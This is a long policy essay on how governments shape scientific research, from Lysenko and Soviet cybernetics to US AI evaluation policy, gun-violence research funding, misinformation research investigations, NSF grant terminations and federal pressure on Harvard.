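Historians agree that Lysenko's main claims were wrong, that Stalin personally secured his victory, and that it greatly damaged Soviet biology. They disagree about how much Marxist ideology, the Cold War, the desperate need for food, and rivalry between groups of biologists contributed. They also disagree about how close the geneticists came to winning. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Party's science section, criticised Lysenko in front of Party officials, and later had to apologise. Many accounts hold that Lysenko nearly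 lost in this period. Borinskaya and colleagues think he was bound to win, and Stalin's letter of 1947 supports their view, although Zhdanov evidently didn't know where Stalin stood. Some recent Russian books portray Lysenko as a patriot and a great scientist. Geneticists and historians have answered them in detail, and the books give no good reason to reopen the scientific question.

### Cybernetics, from pseudoscience to state programme

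Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. The Soviet press began attacking it in 1950, after the poet and journalist Boris Agapov mocked American enthusiasm for thinking machines. The Party's propaganda department was demanding more anti-American material, and other writers followed him, calling cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience. Scholars took these articles as a sign of official policy.

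Soviet engineers kept building computers despite the campaign, and a team near Kyiv had one working by 1951. They could use the machines for weapons calculations as long as they avoided suggesting that computers and brains had anything in common. The campaign therefore did the country much less harm than Lysenko did. It mainly restricted how people could describe their work and which foreign ideas they could discuss openly.

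The reversal began soon after Stalin's death. Anatoly Kitov, a military computer specialist, started lecturing on cybernetics in 1953. He persuaded two eminent mathematicians, Sergei Sobolev and Alexey Lyapunov, to sign a defence of the subject with him, which appeared in the country's main philosophy journal in 1955. By 1961 the Party was promoting cybernetics as a major tool for building communism. Official favour distorted the record too, because it gave researchers in many fields a reason to apply the word "cybernetics" to whatever they were already doing.

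The chronology is fairly settled, but the Party leadership's role is not. Older Western accounts tended to describe a ban imposed from above. The historian Slava Gerovitch found no central plan, and argues that journalists and philosophers built up the campaign by copying one another and guessing what their superiors wanted. If he is right, a few newspaper articles, written without orders from the leadership, were enough to make many scientists careful.

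### American AI measurement since 2025

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory. Under President Biden, it housed the US AI Safety Institute and a consortium that grew to about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. In early March 2025, weeks after President Trump returned to office, NIST sent the consortium's members a revised version of their agreement with it.

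According to a Wired report republished by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, the new text no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills that NIST expected of members. NIST instead asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped the development of tools for tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic content, and asked one working group for testing tools "to expand America's global AI position". Biometric Update, a trade publication, described an instruction to remove all references to the three terms from partners' objectives. The difference between the two accounts is important because removing a term from a list of desired skills does not forbid anyone to study the subject.

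In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from federal guidelines for AI safety, as WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reported. Those guidelines, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, are voluntary. NIST has not abandoned these subjects altogether. In May 2026 it announced that one of the consortium's six new task groups would look for ways to deal with misinformation and other faults in language models used for intelligence analysis.

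On the day the plan came out, the president signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which includes accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", under which developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples of what to avoid include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its pictures, a real fault that led Google to suspend its chatbot's ability to generate images of people in February 2024.

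In December, White House budget director Russell Vought issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to write the two principles into new contracts and to ask suppliers for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and test scores. Agencies may also ask for the results and methods of the supplier's own bias tests, and may end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, judged the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure. The guidance also excludes agencies' work on test methods and standards for general use, so on paper the two principles do not govern how NIST measures AI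 for everyone else.

NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that compliance has been uneven. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term is awkward for evaluators because most researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, and evaluators would want to test whether a given system does.

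The testing continues. In October, the data company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark, the first product of its partnership with the centre. The government chose the subject, and Scale then worked with the centre's staff on 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. In November, the centre asked for public comment on a draft, published with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*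 (2026).

### Which measures reach universities

Most of these measures bind federal agencies and the companies that sell to them.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on university researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium agreement, revised 2025 and 2026 | Organisations that join | Direct, for member universities |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody directly; it recommends action by agencies | Indirect, through voluntary guidelines |
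| "Woke AI" order and guidance, 2025 | Agencies and their suppliers | None, unless the university supplies a model |
| "Super intelligence" order, September 2026 | Federal agencies | None directly |

The Mount Sinai team that tested ChatGPT Health varied its patients' race and sex and published the results in February 2026. Nothing in the order or the guidance prevented this. The National Science Foundation ended many federal research grants in 2025, but it did so by means other than the order or the guidance.

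In May 2026 NIST renamed its consortium the NIST AI Consortium and told existing members to sign an amendment to their agreement. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, posted in July, the amendment limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to one set paragraph, which describes the group's purpose and says that NIST does not endorse products. In the FAQs, NIST also warns that it "will take appropriate action" over statements that go further, and asks members who plan an external piece, such as an opinion article, to send it the draft for clearance.

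NIST has a good reason for part of this rule, since hundreds of companies might otherwise advertise their membership as a government seal of approval. But the rule is much broader than that purpose requires. A university scientist who helped write a consortium test and came to think it was a bad one could not freely say so publicly on behalf of the university. The FAQs do not restrict members' research papers on other subjects, and a university can leave the consortium or decline to join. It would lose influence over federal test methods but no grant, because US law does not let agencies pay their partners under agreements of this kind.

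Outsiders cannot easily find out what members of NIST's AI consortium do not say. FedScoop noted in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. This was already true under Biden.

### A neutrality score that depends on the definition

Vought's guidance names one kind of bias test, in which a tester gives a model pairs of prompts on political topics. The tester might ask for an essay in favour of higher taxes and then one in favour of lower taxes, and compare the two. The guidance sets no scoring rule or pass mark.

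Suppose a test has 100 such pairs. Sixty concern values, such as how high taxes should be. In the other 40, one of the two prompts rests on a factual claim that the evidence clearly contradicts. The false claim appeals to the right in 25 of these pairs (for instance, that human activity has not warmed the climate) and to the left in 15 (for instance, that the genetically modified food on sale is unsafe to eat). Model A writes whatever essay the user requests. Model B does too, except that it corrects the user when a prompt rests on a false claim.

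| Definition of neutrality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats both prompts in a pair alike | 100 | 60 |
| The model's corrections favour neither side overall | 100 | 90 |
| The model treats both sides alike on values and corrects false claims | 60 | 100 |

Under the first definition, B fails all 40 factual pairs. Under the second, it corrects 25 claims that appeal to the right and 15 that appeal to the left, and loses a point for each of the ten extra corrections. That gap depends entirely on the choice of questions, since the same B would score 100 if there were 20 false claims on each side. Under the third definition, B gets a perfect score and A fails every factual pair.

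The order's principle of truth-seeking fits the third definition best, while a supplier could reasonably read "ideological neutrality" as the first. Since suppliers run their own tests, each can choose the definition that gives its product the best score. A model that refused all 200 prompts would score 100 on the first two definitions despite being useless. The third requires someone to decide which claims count as false, and a government that made that decision would control results as well as methods. An independent evaluator can at least publish the questions and all three scores, and let readers choose among them.

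### China's tests for political content

In China the state has taken over much of the decision about what to measure. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state or undermines national unity. A technical document of February 2024 set out a test for these requirements. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, which range from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. When they test a model on a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

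The document also requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history. A national standard with the same purpose took effect in November 2025.

Bellan (2025) reported in *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order could reshape how US tech companies train* that Western researchers soon noticed Chinese models sidestepping questions critical of the Communist Party. A foreign evaluator would count this as a fault, but it can count as a pass in the official test.

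The 2023 measures exempt universities and companies that develop or study models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can run its own tests without state approval. Chinese academics publish much safety research. SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 questions that researchers at Tsinghua University released in 2023, covers offensive language, unfair bias, physical and mental health, illegal activity, ethics and privacy, but has no category for political censorship. China's general censorship rules still apply, and a paper showing that a chatbot misreports the 1989 killings in Beijing would have to state what happened. Researchers in China can therefore publish on many of the faults that worry evaluators elsewhere, but hardly on whether the required political answers are true.

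### Choosing topics and choosing results

The American government's defenders can fairly point out that NIST can't measure everything, so somebody has to set priorities, and voters are entitled to influence what it does with public money. NIST's choice of chemistry for the Scale benchmark is an ordinary example of setting priorities. The government is also a customer, and any customer may ask how a product handles political questions before buying it.

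They can also argue that the earlier vocabulary was political. Biden's order on AI gave priority to preventing discrimination, and Brookings, a research institute critical of Trump's orders, describes Trump's view as the inverse of Biden's. Republicans said in their 2024 platform that Biden's order imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI (The National, 2026). In March 2025 the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) requested the AI Safety Institute's records containing terms such as "harmful bias" and "misinformation".

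Fairness is also contested in the technical literature. A bank's model can approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or the same share of those in each group who would repay. It usually can't do both if the groups repay at different rates. Choosing between these measures is partly a political judgment, and officials made such judgments before 2025 too.

This argument works well for the choice of topics. Dropping fairness from the consortium's list leaves university researchers free to study it and to reach any conclusion. But NIST may then develop no good federal test for fairness, and buyers could wrongly assume that there is no problem because none has been measured.

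The argument is weaker where official wording favours an answer. Trump's order lists the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ways DEI distorts AI. Scholars study and dispute these concepts, so a model that accurately summarised their research could still break the rule on a strict reading. Vought's guidance is worded more carefully. It repeats the order's ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" but omits "such as DEI", so it could apply equally to dogmas of the right. A test based on this wording would set a topic without favouring an answer, provided it could find bias in either direction and the government accepted the score.

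The aim of expanding "America's global AI position" creates a different problem, because NIST must now promote American AI as well as measure it. A finding that a foreign model was safer or more accurate would be useful as measurement but would not help promote American AI. Lysenko's academy also judged techniques that its president was promoting, but Soviet biologists could not publish contrary results elsewhere in the country. American researchers can compare the models themselves and publish the results without NIST's permission, if they can pay for the work.

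## Closing down a research topic through investigations and grant cuts

Many American researchers need government money to study controversial subjects. The officials who award that money depend on Congress for their budgets and often on the president for their jobs. If a topic becomes risky to fund, they can drop it even though no law forbids the research. US research on gun injuries came under this kind of pressure in 1996, and researchers have since measured what followed. Research on online misinformation has faced similar pressure since 2023 and has lost grants, as have several AI projects.

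### The Dickey Amendment

In 1993 *The New England Journal of Medicine* published a study that linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of being killed there. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, partly funded it. Gun-rights groups saw such work as campaigning, and they had some reason to, since Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre, said in 1994 that he wanted Americans to change how they saw guns, as they had with cigarettes.

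Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, argued that the CDC's recommendations showed "an emotional antigun agenda" and amounted to political advocacy at public expense. In 1996 Congress adopted his amendment, which barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". According to *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (Schwartz, 2019), a briefing for members of Congress, an earlier bill would have cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, reportedly what it had spent on gun research the year before. The final bill restored the sum, but Congress directed the same amount to the study of traumatic brain injury.

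The amendment did not mention research. In 2017 CDC officials told congressional auditors that they had always read it as a ban on advocacy, not science. They had limited gun research anyway, because the agency had lost the exact amount it used to spend on the subject and had learned that further cuts could follow. The CDC kept funding some gun studies until Rosenberg lost his job in 1999, after which the money plummeted, according to *Spending bill's gun research line* (Greenberg, 2018), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

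Congress has renewed the restriction every year, and in 2011 extended it to the whole health department, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH told the same auditors that it did not find the wording so limiting, and it continued to fund work on violence and firearm safety. Both agencies were subject to the same wording, but only the CDC had lost its funding for gun research, which suggests that the threat of budget cuts discouraged research more than the wording did.

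### Why officials stopped more than the text required

A study showing that a gun in the home raises the risk of suicide does not advocate gun control, but many readers would take it as an argument for some restrictions. Officials could not know in advance which findings Congress would object to. A 2013 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, quoted by Vice, said that the clause was unclear and that officials would not risk their jobs or their agency's budget to find out what it allowed.

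A made-up example shows why caution made sense to them. Suppose an official could award $300,000 to a gun study, but sees a one-in-twenty chance that an angry committee will respond by cutting $20 million from the centre's budget. The expected loss is $1 million, more than three times the cost of the study, and few people will complain if the study never starts. The official does best to turn it down, even though the study is legal and the cut is unlikely.

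Politicians could also interpret the provision more broadly without changing the law. In 2015 the Republican majority on the House spending committee wrote that it was meant to prevent even the collection of data that "could be used in any manner" to support future limits on guns. Two years later the committee went back to the original phrase. Schwartz points out that an agency could have asked Congress's auditors to rule in advance on whether a particular study was allowed. A favourable ruling would have protected officials from legal penalties, but the committee could still have cut their budget.

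### What happened to gun research

In *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) searched a large database for papers on gun violence in the United States. They calculated these papers as a share of all papers in the same fields each year, so that the general growth of science would not hide a decline, and used a regression to find the years when the trend changed.

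| Period | Yearly change in gun violence's share of papers |
|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% |
| 1996–2002 | +3.0% (not clearly different from zero) |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% |
| 2011–2018 | +20.4% |

At these rates, the share grew about sevenfold in the first period, fell by more than half between 2002 and 2011, and then more than tripled. Rapid growth ended in the year of the amendment, and the decline began six years later. That delay is plausible if researchers were still publishing work funded by earlier grants. The field was small throughout, averaging about 43 papers a year, so modest changes in the number of papers could produce large percentage changes.

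The recovery is harder to explain by federal money, because it began in 2011, the year Congress extended the restriction to NIH and about eight years before the CDC had new funds for the subject. Other funders and greater public interest, especially after the school shooting at Sandy Hook in December 2012, probably account for much of it. The economist John Lott was right when he told a House subcommittee that the amendment had not stopped gun research (Lott, 2019, *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*), but it could still have left the field much smaller than it would otherwise have been.

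Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, estimated how much less research gun violence attracted than its death toll would predict. They used the relationship between deaths and research across 30 leading causes of death to predict the funding and publications for each cause. From 2004 to 2015, gun violence received $22 million in federal research money, 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. It had 1,738 publications, 4.5% of the predicted number. Sepsis killed about as many people, but gun violence received less than 1% of the funding that sepsis did.

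These figures show a large gap but not what caused it. Deaths are only a rough guide to how much research a problem needs, and the comparison has no data from before 1996. Falls received even less funding relative to deaths, although no amendment targeted research on them, and injury research in general has long received little money. But gun violence also received less relative to deaths than road accidents and poisoning did, which is consistent with a political effect. Gun murders also fell sharply after 1993, which may have made the subject seem less urgent. The lost money and the threat of more cuts probably slowed a young field that already had little funding, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

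### How the money came back

President Obama directed the CDC to study the causes of gun violence in January 2013, but Congress did not fund the research. In March 2018 Congress kept the amendment but added a sentence noting the health secretary's view that the CDC "has the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence". According to KFF Health News, many Republicans held that the CDC had been censoring itself, while advocates of the research replied that it had no money for the work. Both explanations fit the CDC's own account. Daniel Webster, who directed a gun policy centre at Johns Hopkins University, told Greenberg he did not think the new sentence changed anything, because it came with no funds.

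Congress supplied $25 million in late 2019, half for the CDC and half for NIH. From 2020 to 2022, five federal agencies together awarded about $54 million a year for research on preventing gun injuries, according to figures in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The wording that had once accompanied a near-halt was still in force, which is further evidence that Congress's attitude mattered more than the text of the law.

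The new funding could not immediately make up for what the field had failed to build. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* attributes a "disordered and highly segmented" system of gun-injury data to the decades without funding. The new funding is also insecure, as a 2025 House spending bill proposed eliminating the CDC's $12.5 million for the subject, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

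### Misinformation research under investigation

The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied the abuse of online services. Before the 2020 election it joined the University of Washington and two other organisations in the Election Integrity Partnership, whose staff and students looked for false claims about voting. They reported some of these claims to social media companies, and passed on some complaints from state and local election officials. The researchers had no power to remove anything themselves, but by the partnership's own count, the companies labelled, removed or otherwise restricted about 35% of the links it reported.

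In January 2023 the new Republican majority in the House of Representatives created a subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, chaired by Jim Jordan of Ohio. That spring Jordan demanded that Stanford, the University of Washington and other institutions hand over their communications with the government and technology companies. Stanford produced thousands of documents but resisted giving up some internal records, including some involving students, and Jordan threatened legal action. Congress is entitled to ask how public money and official contacts influence speech, but answering such a demand takes lawyers and months of researchers' time, whatever the documents contain.

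In February 2024 the committee's staff turned to AI in a report called *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*. It concerned an NSF programme worth about $39 million. NSF had paid 12 teams to develop tools for judging whether online material was trustworthy, then chosen six for larger grants. A University of Michigan team was developing WiseDex, an AI system to help moderators find posts that broke their companies' rules. The staff quoted notes for a presentation in which the team offered to relieve companies of "the difficult responsibility of censorship", and concluded that NSF was paying for automated censorship.

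NSF replied that it had no role in deciding what companies allow on their sites. It was also following a law passed by Congress and signed by President Trump in December 2020, which directed it to support research on manipulated and synthetic media, including ways to detect them. Part of Congress was therefore investigating NSF for a programme that developed the kind of tools Congress had told it to fund.

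WiseDex was a tool for moderators rather than an evaluation of an AI system, but the two need much of the same material. A researcher testing how often a chatbot repeats false claims about vaccines or elections must collect claims on those subjects and decide which are false, and a moderation tool needs the same list. Anyone who objects to academics making that judgment could also object to the chatbot test, even though the test removes nothing from the internet.

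### The lawsuits and the Stanford group

Opponents of this research also went to court. In 2022, Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials pressed social media companies to suppress lawful speech. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana mostly agreed and barred officials from working with the Stanford group and its partners to have such speech removed. An appeal court struck out that part of the order. In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to overturn the rest and send the case back to the lower courts. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek the order because they had not adequately linked the restrictions on their own posts to the government. It therefore did not decide whether officials had gone beyond persuading the companies to coercing them.

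Another suit, filed in May 2023, targeted researchers directly. The founder of the right-wing website Gateway Pundit and a Louisiana activist accused Stanford, members of its group and others of conspiring with the government to censor. America First Legal, founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, represented the plaintiffs. A defendant in such a case must pay for a defence even if the claim eventually fails.

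The Stanford Internet Observatory shrank before the courts had settled the matter. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, left in November 2023. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed the contract of the research manager, Renée DiResta, that only a few staff remained, and that the university had spent millions of dollars on legal defence. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the group because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants would soon run out and that work on child safety would continue.

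Both accounts may be partly true, since a group under subpoena would struggle to raise money. The University of Washington's centre also faced Jordan's demands but kept studying election rumours through 2024, so the investigations did not close every group they reached. AI evaluation could also lose useful work when a group like Stanford's closes. In December 2023, the Stanford group found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The dataset's owners withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. Few people would call this work partisan, but it came from the same small group as the election research and depended on the same organisation.

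### From a senator's list to terminated grants

In October 2024 the staff of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, published a report on NSF. They searched for terms such as "equity" and "climate justice" and identified 3,483 "questionable projects" that they said promoted DEI or "advanced neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda". Democrats on the House science committee found that the list treated scientific terms such as "biodiversity" as signs of DEI, according to Zimmer and Miller (2025) of *The New York Times*.

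On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump signed an order against what he called federal censorship. Officials from his Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) arrived at NSF on 14 April, and the agency began terminating grants on 18 April. The spreadsheet behind Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* lists about 430 grants worth $328 million in the first wave. DOGE gave lower figures of 402 grants and $233 million in savings. The totals may differ partly because universities had already spent some of the money.

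Most of these grants concerned DEI, especially in science education. Nearly two dozen covered disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems, or a scholarship program for cybersecurity students. More cuts followed each Friday. By mid-May NSF had ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $1 billion, according to a list attributed to two researchers who tracked the cuts in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025). Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reports that NIH and NSF together terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants across 2025, leaving about $3 billion unspent. Some of that money has since been restored.

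In its guidance, NSF (2025) said that it had always set priorities within the policies of Congress and the administration, and that it could not fund awards that no longer matched them. It would not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or "malinformation" (true material used misleadingly) that "could be used to infringe" Americans' protected speech. The guidance also lists misinformation and disinformation without qualification among the subjects of terminated awards, which suggests that the last phrase did not limit the cuts to research that posed a real threat to speech. The phrase "could be used" is also as broad as it was in the House committee's reading of the Dickey Amendment, because somebody could misuse almost any finding about how people come to believe false things.

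NSF went much further than the CDC had in the 1990s by stopping projects halfway. It normally ended an award after finding that a researcher had broken the terms, and the researcher could appeal. NSF refused appeals of the new terminations because, it said, it was not accusing anyone of a fault, so there was nothing to dispute.

### The AI projects among them

News reports identify three AI projects clearly enough to describe. They do not give a total, and any total would depend on how broadly one defined AI research.

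| Project | Where | Relation to AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A tool to detect AI-generated photos and videos | Rochester Institute of Technology | Checks what AI systems produce, not the systems themselves |
| Improving public understanding of AI | University of Colorado Boulder | Helps people judge AI products |
| How AI tools could reduce bias in medical information | A computer scientist whom the report does not name | Close to evaluation, since the bias has to be measured |

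The second grant was one of three that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, held from NSF. She had thought it "totally safe". She received no official explanation and guessed that the word "misinformation" in the project's summary was to blame. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* noted that teaching people about AI was also a priority of Trump's education department.

Other researchers suspected that officials had searched for words without reading the proposals. Eric Wustrow, an engineer at the same university, lost a grant to help people get around internet censorship in countries such as China and Iran. A project on bird feeders used the word "diversity" only about birds, although it also sought to involve more disabled people and people of colour. Another terminated grant was for research on immune cells in the eye, and its summary mentioned the cells' "diversity". NSF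 says it has no list of forbidden words, but Blake (2026) reports in *CSU System Researchers Sue Trump Administration Over Grant Cancellations* that the agency adopted Cruz's method to choose which grants to end.

Word searches would be especially crude in AI evaluation. "Bias" can mean unfair treatment of a group or a statistical error, "diversity" can describe the range of questions in a test, and "misinformation" is a standard heading in safety tests. Researchers could avoid some of these terms, but their proposals would then be harder for expert reviewers to assess and for other scientists to find.

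Despite these cuts, NSF names AI as one of the administration's priorities, and its rules still allow researchers to compare people by race or sex when the comparison is essential to the question. A test like the one at Mount Sinai, which varied patients' race and sex, could qualify. But the researchers would find it hard to predict whether an official would agree, and whether that agreement would last until the end of the grant.

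### Did the research serve censorship?

The administration's case starts from a sound principle. The US Constitution forbids the government to suppress lawful opinions, so the government should not be able to pay universities to help private companies suppress them. Supporters can point out that Facebook removed claims that the coronavirus was man-made until May 2021, when it decided that the question was open. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote to Jim Jordan that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company over Covid-19 posts and that he regretted not resisting more. If scholars supply the labels, tools and lists of offending posts, their politics may influence whose speech the companies remove.

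Researchers answer that studying false claims is different from deciding what to do about them. Companies made those decisions under their own rules. Myers reports that there is no evidence that any of the cancelled studies led to the censorship of Americans, and that none of the grant summaries the newspaper reviewed called for censoring content. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, was studying why people come to believe lies they hear repeatedly. Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, was looking for ways to get users to check the sources of their own posts. Drew Margolin of Cornell University wanted to help people respond to harassment and falsehood without moderators or regulators, and called it "a free speech way of addressing speech".

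The administration's argument is strongest for projects that reported posts to companies or built tools to help remove them. A government could reasonably decline to fund that work, or fund it only if the university kept a clear distance from the companies' decisions. The argument hardly applies to Fazio's psychology research, and it counts against terminating Wustrow's grant, since he was trying to defeat censorship. A government worried about misuse could also have written narrower conditions into future grants. The breadth of the terminations is the main reason to doubt that protecting speech was their only purpose. The State Department has since applied visa restrictions to some foreigners who worked on misinformation.

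AI evaluators can fairly easily keep measuring content separate from removing it. Testing whether a chatbot invents facts about a candidate does not restrict any citizen's speech. But the results may lead a company to change its product, and a politician who likes the chatbot's answers may call the change censorship.

### The legal response

In June 2025 researchers at the University of California sued the administration over terminated grants from several agencies, including NSF. The first-named plaintiff, Neeta Thakur, is a lung doctor who had been studying the effects of wildfire smoke. On 23 June Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction in *Thakur v. Trump*, ordering the agencies to restore the grants while the case continued. She found that the agencies had likely broken the law in two ways, by using form letters that did not explain why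 a particular grant had to end and by punishing researchers for views that the government associated with DEI.

An appeals court refused to suspend the order in August 2025. That month, in a separate case about NIH, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that claims for money from terminated grants probably belong in a special court for contract disputes. That case was about administrative law, so it weakened challenges to unexplained termination letters more than challenges based on free speech. The litigation over Harvard's frozen grants raises some of the same questions.

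NSF reinstated awards after Judge Lin's order, but the order protected only University of California researchers, so it did not cover Fazio, Van Alstyne and Fiesler, who worked elsewhere. The reinstated projects had still lost months, and NSF had to advise universities on what to do when a project's lead scientist had already left or the interruption had badly delayed the work.

On 30 October 2026 three professors at California State University, a separate system from the University of California, brought their own suit against NSF. Their grants concerned climate education, teacher training and participation in science, not AI. They argue that NSF ended the grants because of opinions it inferred from certain words, and ask the court to forbid further terminations based on researchers' "political or academic viewpoints". A ruling in their favour could help an AI researcher who lost a grant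 over a word like "misinformation". But it would not oblige NSF to fund that researcher's next proposal, and rejecting new proposals leaves much less evidence than cancelling hundreds of grants in a day.

### A proposed rule for all federal grants

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wants to make this kind of control routine. On 29 May 2026, it and 41 other agencies proposed new government-wide rules for federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes the two changes that matter most for research.

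Before an agency made an award, senior political appointees would review applications to check that discretionary grants "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. Scientific experts would still assess the proposals. Agencies could also end a grant, to the extent the law permits, whenever they decided it was in their own interest. An agency can already terminate an award that no longer serves its priorities, and NSF used that wording in 2025. The new text would add the "national interest" as a reason and let agencies suspend grants on similarly broad grounds.

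OMB says that the proposed rule would improve "transparency, accountability, and oversight" and prevent waste and unlawful discrimination, according to the law firm Dorsey. Some outside check is reasonable because expert reviewers can favour their own field's habits, but an appointee would not need to show that the reviewers had made a mistake. *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses*, a paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute, warns that an official could reject an application to punish its author for an unrelated opinion and simply cite the president's priorities.

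The proposal drew an unusually large number of public comments. *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports at least 164,000, while Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports almost half a million. Members of both parties in Congress opposed the rule. A temporary spending law that Trump signed on 2 September forbids OMB to complete the rule, or one substantially like it, before 11 December. The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026), but it also kept the government open, so not everyone who voted for it did so to oppose the rule.

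Several agencies then began to write similar provisions into their own policies. NSF was one of them, but after reading thousands of comments it removed the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the biologists' association AIBS. In early December 2026 the rule was still blocked but not withdrawn. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* estimated that Congress had barely five working days left to agree on new spending legislation before the block expired. If OMB completes the rule, opponents are likely to sue.

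Under the proposed wording, a political appointee could defend either approving or rejecting an application to test American AI models. One appointee might approve it because finding faults helps American companies build better products, while another might reject it because the study would embarrass an industry the president wants to promote. A university would also have to decide whether to hire a research engineer for three years on a grant that the agency could end at any time in its own interest.

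## Pressure on whole universities through frozen grants and governing boards

In 2025, NSF chose most of the grants it terminated based on their subject. Other officials that year withheld money from whole universities, regardless of research subject, in disputes over campus protests, admissions and hiring. A large university may hold hundreds of federal grants, so a threat to all of them can win concessions from its president that a threat to one could not. A government can also take control of a university by choosing its governing board, as Hungary's government did. In either case, an AI evaluation group can lose its funding or its university's support even if nobody in government has heard of it.

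### The demands on Harvard

Protests spread across American universities after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza. Many Jewish and Israeli students at Harvard experienced hostility. In January 2025 President Trump told agencies to look for ways to combat antisemitism. On 31 March a federal task force announced that it was reviewing more than $8.7 billion in funding to Harvard. Judge Allison Burroughs of the federal court in Boston later described what followed in her ruling, *Memorandum and Order* (Burroughs, 2025).

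On 11 April the U.S. government (2025) sent Harvard ten sets of reforms that the university would have to accept to keep its federal money. Each year until at least the end of 2028, an outside auditor acceptable to the government would check every department for "viewpoint diversity". A department that failed would have to hire a "critical mass" of new faculty, and if it seemed incapable of doing so, a neighbouring department would take over its hiring. Harvard would also have to close all its DEI programmes, ban masks, hand over its hiring and admissions data, and disclose every source of foreign money. Untenured faculty would lose power to tenured professors committed to the changes.

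Several terms in the letter would have affected people who evaluate AI, though none concerned AI itself. The viewpoint audit covered every field, including computer science, and the government did not define "viewpoint". The government also wanted a separate audit of programmes that fuelled antisemitism or showed "ideological capture". Its list included the Medical School and the School of Public Health, where a researcher might well test a medical chatbot.

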